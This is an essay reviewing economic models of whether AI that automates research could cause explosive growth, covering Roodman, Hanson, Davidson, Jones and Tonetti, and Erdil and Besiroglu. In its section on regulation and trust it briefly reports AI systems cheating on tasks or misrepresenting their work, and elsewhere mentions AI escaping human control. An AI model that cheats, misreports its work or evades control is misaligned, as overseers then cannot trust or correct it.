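In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion (in 1990 dollars), which is four million people multiplied by $400 a year each, a standard estimate of subsistence. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. For the years in between, he combined existing estimates of population and output per person. Where estimates of output per person were missing, he assumed that it rose in step with population.

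Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything that comes after it, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting in 10,000 BCE, the median one explodes in 1527, but some explode thousands of years earlier and others haven't done so by 5000 CE. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical version, estimates b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the economy of 2019, the estimated chance that it never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible rather than inevitable. The median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

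Davidson calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. Karnofsky also relied on Davidson's report on explosive growth.

Nobody, including Roodman, thinks output will become infinite. He offers several ways to understand the result:

- An infinity is a sign that someone has pushed an equation beyond the conditions it suits, and often that some major change is coming.
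- The mathematics treats innovation as instant and continuous. Real inventions take time to spread, so output would become enormous but stay finite.
- The model leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of them that economic activity uses up, the explosion began and then turned into a crash.
- The model fixes how much people invest, and they would presumably change their behaviour if the economy started doubling every year.

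Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and might spike or plunge. Karnofsky takes "infinite" to mean the fastest growth possible before we hit the limits, which is a little more optimistic than Roodman's reading.

The model fits most of history well, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulations. But it fits poorly in the two periods that matter most here. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, while growth since 1990 has been surprisingly low.

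With b at 0.55, the simple formula implies that for an explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the economy should already have been growing by about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula gives an explosion in the late 2060s. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median projected date was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with the data through 2019.

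### Hanson's growth modes

Growth may instead have sped up in a few sudden jumps, with steady growth in between. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits three of these steady periods, or "modes," to world output since two million BC. He places the evolution of animal brains before them, when maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years.

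| Mode | Doubling time | Became the dominant mode | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The date for industry looks late because, in Hanson's model, the industrial mode takes over from farming very gradually. This slow transition is also why the economy still took about 15 years to double when he wrote.

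If another jump were about as large as the earlier ones, the economy's doubling time would shrink by a factor of 140 to 250, from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought we might see such a transition within the next century.

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best simple curve of accelerating growth, which went to infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parts, so we should expect it to fit better. And a forecast based on three earlier jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains, can't be very reliable. If the industrial mode had multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's simpler version, which adds the modes together, gives dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The world economy also hasn't moved towards doubling every 6.3 years, which would mean growth of almost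 12% a year.

### How much do we know about ancient growth?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the ancient data are too poor to show steady acceleration. He examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found most of the data "extremely unreliable". Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The best-grounded of the newer archaeological estimates Garfinkel looked at were, if anything, slightly at odds with Kremer's claim. He concluded that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, and that we have less reason to expect a future growth explosion than others had supposed.

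Roodman tested his results against errors in the ancient data. He multiplied or divided the oldest figures by almost three, with smaller changes for later dates, and the median projected date of the explosion moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction. Garfinkel worries that each figure could be wrong in its own way, which would hide real changes in the growth rate between dates or create false ones.

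Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a long comment on the post. He agreed that the population estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show whether growth was speeding up, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for year 1 could change the answer. But he didn't think this favoured sudden jumps. A model with several separate growth rates has more parameters, so it should have to fit the data much better before we prefer it. And in the data since 1500, the only period whose figures Garfinkel trusts, growth clearly accelerates over several centuries.

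Roodman also replied, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He pointed out that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether b equals 1, as in Kremer's paper, although any b above zero leads to infinity, and his own estimate is only 0.55. But he found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all behind us, and wondered whether data this bad could support anything better than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

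Garfinkel seems right that we can't tell whether growth before about 1500 accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. But it is not in dispute that growth later became much faster. On Roodman's figures, output grew by an average of about 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1820, and by about 2.3% a year from 1820 to 2019. Even if the estimate of output in 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of ten, the average growth rate up to 1820 would still be between about 0.03% and 0.07%.

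### The steady growth of the last century

The best data are the most recent, and they give the least support to the idea that growth is accelerating. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Roodman estimates that it has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820.

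Even a constant growth rate may be too optimistic an assumption. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a roughly constant percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it grows by a constant amount, so the percentage falls as productivity rises. In the equation above, that would be b = −1 for productivity, far below 0.55. This doesn't rule out acceleration, because an economy can still grow faster than its productivity by adding workers and machines.

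Davidson replies that the steadiness shouldn't surprise us. In the models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so the number of people looking for them has to keep growing just to keep growth constant. Growth speeds up only if extra output leads to extra people, and in rich countries it no longer does. This explains both the ancient acceleration and its end. It also makes Roodman's date of 2047 hard to rely on, because if what drove the acceleration has stopped working and nothing replaces it, the old curve is a poor guide to the future.

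### Is there room for another acceleration?

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, but thinks little would change if the fit turned out to be wrong. Another burst of growth would continue a long acceleration, and even if history is instead a series of separate growth modes, a new and much faster mode has appeared before and could appear again. Hanson's attempt to project the next mode gives a result much like Roodman's. Karnofsky admits that his case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rely on separate modes.

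He mainly uses this history to answer people who say that growth has always been a few percent a year, so predicting an explosion requires extraordinary evidence. On either reading of the history, growth has changed enormously at least once, and someone extrapolating from the thousands of years before 1700 would not have predicted the change.

The historical record works less well as a forecast. One or two past jumps in growth don't make another likely in any particular century, and Garfinkel's one-off transition could be the last. The projected dates don't help much, since several have already passed and Roodman's moved back by sixteen years when he added the most recent data. The record makes explosive growth this century easier to take seriously, but gives little reason to expect it without a specific cause, such as AI that can do the work of the missing researchers.

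## How AI that does research could make growth explode

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* uses an imaginary machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to show how AI could speed up growth. One person walks into the Duplicator and two walk out, both with the same skills and memories. Each copy costs something to make, but there is no limit on the number. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the Nobel laureate who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could work in physics and computer science as well as biology. Karnofsky thinks the machine could set off explosive growth by restoring a feedback loop that stopped working in the nineteenth century.

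### The loop and how it broke

His example of the loop uses very small numbers:

1. Two people live on two units of food.
2. Each has an idea that doubles food production, so output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units.
3. Eight units feed eight people, who have eight ideas. The best ideas are already taken, so each new one multiplies output by only 1.5. Output rises to 8 × 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 205 units.
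4. Now there are 205 people, with 205 ideas.

More ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Even if each idea in the next round added 1%, 205 of them would multiply output by almost eight.

The example is exaggerated, since most people never have an idea that raises everyone's output by half. Karnofsky also gives a milder version, in which 100 people produce 100 units a year, it takes ten units to make one more copy, and productivity starts out growing by 5% a year. Little happens at first, but eventually the numbers get too big for his spreadsheet. When he makes the population grow at a constant rate instead, the spreadsheet runs for about a thousand years without trouble.

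There is some evidence that the loop once operated. Davidson cites Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matches their ranking by technology in 1500, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may have come out ahead because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

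The loop broke with the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Davidson dates it to about 1880 in developed countries. With the Duplicator, more output would again lead to more people, without the twenty years it takes to raise a child. AI that automates research, which Karnofsky calls PASTA, would have the same effect. Extra output would pay for more computers to run more AI researchers, which would produce more ideas.

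### An equation for ideas

Economists often describe this process with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology and t is time. L is the number of workers, assuming that a fixed share of them do research, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is below 1, progress speeds up by less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

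Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

δL<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

If the number of workers is fixed, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom keeps rising, so growth slows. With β = 1, technology that grows by 2 per cent a year now will grow by only 1 per cent a year once it has doubled. Growth can stay constant only if the number of workers keeps rising. If that number rises by n per cent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/β per cent a year.

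The result is very different if output can buy workers. Suppose output is A × L, so that twice as many workers, with twice as many machines, produce twice as much. If a share s of output pays for new workers, at a cost of one unit each, the workforce gains sAL workers a year, so its growth rate is sAL/L, or sA. This rate rises whenever technology improves, so growth accelerates even if ideas are getting much harder to find. Davidson explains that this happens because any number of factories can use the same idea. Doubling the workers and machines therefore doubles output even without new ideas, and better technology raises it further.

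Inputs in fixed supply, such as land, weaken the effect. If output is A × L<sup>1−a</sup>, where a is the importance of the fixed input, growth accelerates only if λ/β is greater than a. This condition is easy to meet when a is 0.1, but it gets harder to meet as the economy depends more on fixed inputs.

### Davidson's report

In a 2021 report, Davidson examines whether economics gives us good reason to rule out explosive growth by 2100. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The economy would then double every two to three years, as he notes in a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021).

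He began with the models economists use to project output to 2100. Most assume technology improves at a constant rate, and they often take population from United Nations projections. These models can't produce explosive growth, because in them higher output doesn't lead to more people or more ideas. Their steady forecasts are therefore weak evidence against an explosion.

His main argument for taking an explosion seriously is the ideas loop, with AI systems in place of people. He also examines how models of recent growth change if machines can do people's work. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last, because the workers are already busy. Machines that need no workers remove this limit, so investing output in more of them can speed up growth. Finally, he points out that growth has sped up before and could do so again.

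Davidson found constant growth harder to explain than he had expected. Most models produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and even a slight change sends growth towards zero or infinity. Pietro Peretto's 2020 model avoids this because new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. But it also implies, implausibly, that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the last century. If so, growth should slow as population growth does, unless AI does the work that the additional people would have done.

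He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain" and that stagnation is plausible too. The economist Benjamin Jones called the report balanced and thought-provoking in his review, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*.

The report lists many objections, including that 30% annual growth is far outside anything on record and that no part of the economy shows signs of explosive growth. In the most recent expert survey Davidson could find, all the respondents thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Davidson replies that the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention advanced AI. That is a fair criticism, but they may have given the same answers anyway. Probably the most serious objection is that a few tasks AI can't do might hold back all the rest.

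### AI that improves AI

More recent work concentrates on a smaller loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

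The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

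Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate in Jones's equation becomes a constant times A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually put this as a ratio, the returns to research:

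r = λ/β

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough new AI researchers to pay for the next doubling. If it is below 1, progress gradually fades. This is a much harder test than the one for the whole economy, where output could also pay for more machines.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI in 2025 and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They then work out how quickly progress would accelerate:

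1. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
3. A tenfold speed-up takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. Efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would take 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 months and so on, or about 17 months in total.

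After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The input value of 1.40 for λ looks odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, while the usual version of the equation doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same r, the speed-up takes about 23 months, so the result doesn't depend much on λ. It does depend on r, which is very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r includes values below 1.

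Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the researchers who published papers, which could make their estimate of r too high or too low. The data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the gains they attribute to better software may have needed bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which would make r too low. And r has to drop below 1 eventually, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

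The calculation also assumes that nothing else slows progress. AI researchers need chips for experiments, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Training takes time too. By the ninth doubling, efficiency would be doubling every two weeks, but the training run, the longest part of making a new model, can now take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly or by making training much faster.

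Ord calls this delay, the time it takes to go once around the loop, the "generation time". If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so AI can't become infinitely capable by a particular date, however much each round achieves. Hardly anyone expected that to happen. The delay doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation improved on the last by a larger factor than the one before.

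### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The calculation so far treats better software as more researchers of the same quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He distinguishes progress in efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI already performs, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

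In his model, growth explodes only if AI becomes both cheaper and more capable. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. More capable AI isn't enough either, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks without running any more AI researchers.

Tadepalli estimates r separately for capability and efficiency. His estimate for capability is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has been growing quickly, and on how long research tasks usually take people. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of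 the simulations, so it seems more likely than capability to hold back growth.

An efficiency return of 1.07 is just above the threshold, where small differences matter a lot. The table applies Chan and colleagues' method to several estimates of r, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The estimates for language models and computer vision come from Ho and Whitfill, and the one for computer chess is an earlier estimate that Tadepalli cites.

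| What r measures | r | Doublings needed | Time to a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 7 | about 15 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 16 | about 2.5 years |
| Efficiency of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 51 | about 7.6 years |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | – | never |

Fifty-one doublings would make software about two quadrillion times as efficient. Software would very probably reach some limit before that, so an r of 1.07 would produce something closer to steady progress than to an explosion.

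These estimates all describe what might happen as AI takes over research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already improves AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They roughly estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

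They compare this with reports from Anthropic's staff. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the company's models gained about 16 points, and staff said AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, and the true figure is probably lower because people tend to overestimate such gains. So the loop was too weak over that period. But Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, and we can't infer from a past average how much the next point will add.

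### From software to the physical economy

A software explosion would give us much better AI on the same chips, but growth of 30% a year would also need far more factories, power stations and goods. In an endnote on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes how robots could mine the metal and run the factories while digital workers designed better chips and solar panels. They would only have to replace people in the jobs needed to build more computers, which would then run more digital workers. He makes the point about digital people, but it applies just as well to PASTA.

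Money could connect the two loops sooner. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI raises a company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better still. They note that this already happens in individual companies. The software loop then needn't be strong enough by itself, because progress accelerates when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. The software loop has a strength of about 0.6 (9% per point, against a threshold of 15%), so the economic loops would have to add more than 0.4, but nobody has good measurements of their strength.

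Several things could stop an explosion in AI progress from spreading to the rest of the economy. AI may get extremely good at tasks where it can check its own answers quickly, such as making code run faster, but improve much less at other work. Biology experiments also have to wait for cells to grow. Chan and colleagues say that even AI that is better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments, setting up supply chains for special materials and complying with regulations all take time. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

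These delays are a stronger argument against explosive growth happening soon than against it ever happening. Today's factories would have to build the first robot-run factories at roughly today's speed, but later ones might be built faster. Karnofsky's hypothesis also depends more on new technology than on GDP. If AI learned how to build digital people, or escaped human control, while the economy was still growing by 3% a year, the century could be as important as he suggests.

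## What happens if AI can automate almost everything but not all

The growth loops in Karnofsky's argument need AI that does everything people do to advance science and technology. After readers responded to the series, he decided that this requirement was its weakest point. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he considers AI that can do only 99% of the work. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. He thinks the other 1% could plausibly become a bottleneck that nobody can speed up, limiting the pace of the whole process.

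This also makes expert forecasts harder to interpret. In surveys, experts estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they may be picturing slightly weaker machines. Karnofsky points out that AI almost as capable as the kind he describes could have much less effect.

### Steps that follow one another

Suppose a research project used to take people 100 weeks, and its steps have to happen in order. AI now does 90 weeks' worth of the work ten times as fast, while people still need ten weeks for the rest. The project then takes 9 + 10 = 19 weeks, which is about five times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten weeks.

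In general, if people keep a share h of the original time and AI does the rest n times as fast, the speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/n)

If a fraction h of a project's original time went to work that must still be done at human speed, AI can make the whole project at most 1/h times as fast. The limit is 10 times if h is 10%, and 100 times if h is 1%.

A hundredfold speed-up would still mean about a century of progress every year. But Karnofsky also imagines 100,000 years of progress in ten years, a 10,000-fold speed-up. At that rate, people could contribute no more than 24 minutes of work to a project that used to take 4,000 hours.

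The limit applies to the speed of each project. With enough laboratories, AI could still run thousands of projects side by side, though that helps less when each project needs the results of the one before.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In most of the economy, more of one thing can partly make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily this works. If σ is 1 or more, an infinite amount of work on some tasks would make total output infinite. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, or "weak links", and output stays finite however much work is done on some of them. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a fault that better engines couldn't have made up for.

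Weak links lead to Baumol's cost disease. Say a laboratory spends half its budget on computing and half on bench work, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper, it will take up only about 9% of the budget, so making it cheaper still will hardly help. The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that whole economies behave like this. Farming became much more productive and shrank as a share of GDP, while services that were hard to improve took up a larger share.

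In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, yet growth is steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because their few tasks are essential and expensive. They add that if research also depends on essential tasks that AI can't do, these can prevent explosive growth even when AI does most of the research.

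Charles Jones, one of the three, develops the argument in his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. He gives radiologists as another example in his slides. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

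The calculations behind the essay come from a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result equals the limit for steps in sequence. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes weak links matter even more. The table applies their formula to several cases.

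| Share of GDP that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

If σ is 0.3, infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy would raise output by only 19%. But the results in the bottom rows depend almost entirely on σ.

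### How long the weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread when it produces new ideas that lead to more automation. In their slower scenario, machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040 (13% in Jones's slides from May 2026). Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always requires people.

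In the slower scenario, whether 3% of tasks stay human forever makes no visible difference for 75 years. How fast AI takes over ordinary tasks may therefore matter more this century than whether it ever takes over the last few.

The measurements behind these scenarios are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in different years, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that in private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation has been half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

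Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the faster scenario is too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, concludes that AI will have only modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

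### What happens to the workers AI replaces

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at the AI research group Epoch AI, get much bigger gains from a similar model in their review *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They let people move to the tasks that AI can't do. If only 5% of tasks still need people, each of those tasks can have 20 times as many workers. With σ at 0.3, output then multiplies by about 72, compared with 3.6 if people can't move.

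If a share f of tasks stays human, their formula for the gain is

(1 / f)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were one-third, which the paper considers pessimistic, output would rise 89-fold if humans still had to do 5% of tasks, 32-fold if they had to do 10%, and 8-fold if they had to do 25%.

Whether this counts as explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, depends on how long the rise takes. A 72-fold rise could sustain 30% growth for about 16 years, but spread over 40 years it would average only 11% a year. A 3.6-fold rise could sustain 30% growth for less than five years.

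Many people could probably change jobs over a few decades, so it seems reasonable to assume that they do when estimating GDP. That assumption is less reasonable for research. A former accountant might retrain as an electrician or a carer, but few could replace a virologist's judgement, and adding people doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. The larger estimates therefore support Karnofsky's argument less than they first appear to.

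The value of σ is also in dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for how easily American firms substitute machines for workers. But Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from substitution between tasks, because firms also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, so the published estimates may overstate σ. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where AI does most of the work.

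The general pattern is the same in both models. Growth is slow while many weak links remain, and most of the gain comes when AI removes the last ones. Erdil and Besiroglu show that even if AI took over tasks at a constant rate, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end.

### Physical experiments

A biologist who saves eight hours of a 40-hour week by using AI can do at most a quarter more work. If AI mainly helps her think of hypotheses, testing them may become the bottleneck, because she still has to wait for experiments to finish.

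If AI produced ideas faster than a scientist could test them in her laboratory, her backlog would grow. She could still test as many ideas as before, and having more to choose from might help her pick better ones. AI that could also run the laboratory would help far more.

Current AI systems are a long way from automating almost everything. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. However, the system can only do experiments on a computer. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) finds that AI systems in science still depend on people to formulate problems and evaluate results, and on good institutions and research infrastructure.

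Karnofsky suggests that AI might replace some physical experiments with simulations or learn much more from each one. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that robotics could be slow to automate and call this one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth. They still think it unlikely to be decisive, because in the studies they rely on, AI takes at most 30 to 40 years to go from first affecting the economy to being able to do everything. Their reply covers the time needed to develop robots, but not experiments that are slow no matter who runs them.

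### Chips, energy and land

AI workers need hardware, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million of them, fewer than the American workforce. Matching one human worker would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity. At that price, growth in their model is 30% a year if people invest about a fifth of output. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though those prices were halving about every two and a half years.

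Factories may be harder to multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu's closest precedent is China, whose economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, half the rate their argument requires. They expect AI to make up the difference by helping to build the factories. That may be right in the long run, but some equipment is very specialised. Jones's examples of weak links include the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for chip factories.

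Energy and land are less of a problem. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth could supply about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that buildings cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if people used neither more efficiently, output could grow more than 60-fold, enough for about 16 years of growth at 30% a year. An unexpected shortage is harder to rule out. Based on how often such limits have appeared in the past, they calculate a 40% chance that a new one would stop growth from speeding up tenfold, though their final estimate is substantially lower.

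### Regulation and trust

Governments could limit large training runs or forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would hold growth down for decades, because any country that allowed AI would gain enormous wealth and military power. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers took the technology abroad anyway. Training AI also gets cheaper as software improves, so regulators would have to watch more and more people.

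The English example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. It is less relevant to domestic rules that slow a technology's use, such as those requiring safety trials for new drugs. These rules could delay medical research by years without any international agreement, though they'd do little to stop a company from improving its own software.

People may also have to check AI's work because they can't trust it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* warns that AI systems are sometimes confidently wrong and that this could persist. If a person has to approve every important result, progress can go no faster than people can approve results. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where this leaves 25% of tasks to people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one-third, and concede that it might well prevent explosive growth. By their formula, output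 would still rise eightfold, but growth would reach 30% a year only if that rise took less than about eight years.

Some companies already supervise AI less closely. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that the share of its research and development work done by AI under only loose human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so handing over more work to them may be risky. Competition could push companies to remove the bottleneck of human supervision before the systems are trustworthy enough.

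### Human demand

People may want other people to do some jobs even when AI can do them better. Computers beat every human at chess, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing work such as running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night for decades.

Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5% to 10% of today's tasks. If σ is 0.7, which they consider realistic, output could still grow by a factor of about 2,000 to 20,000, so they think human preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. If σ is 0.3, the factor is only 27 to 72, which would make the timing important again. But this bottleneck hardly affects Karnofsky's argument, because AI could still design better chips, robots or weapons while people paid most of their income to human teachers and nurses.

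Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and consider each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Yet, assuming AI can do nearly all human work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even. Several small risks can add up to a large one, although these overlap because many depend on σ. Open Philanthropy helped fund the review, so it isn't entirely independent of the work it supports.

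### Would automating a few industries be enough?

Karnofsky accepts that his argument needs extreme automation, but he thinks this may be necessary only in a small part of the economy. AI systems might develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space. Each would help produce more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

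This is a good reply to arguments from GDP. Schools and courts may be weak links in the whole economy, but a solar panel factory can expand without them. The group of industries could also start very small. If it made up 0.1% of the world economy and doubled every year, it would be as big as today's whole economy in about ten years.

The reply is weaker against bottlenecks inside those industries. They can keep doubling only if every essential input doubles too, including mines, building sites and chipmaking machines. Robots would have to do nearly all the physical work, and Jones notes that developing self-driving cars has already taken more than 20 years since the American government's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Space has plenty of energy and metal, but people would first have to build the equipment on Earth and launch it, and permits and local opposition could still delay that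 work.

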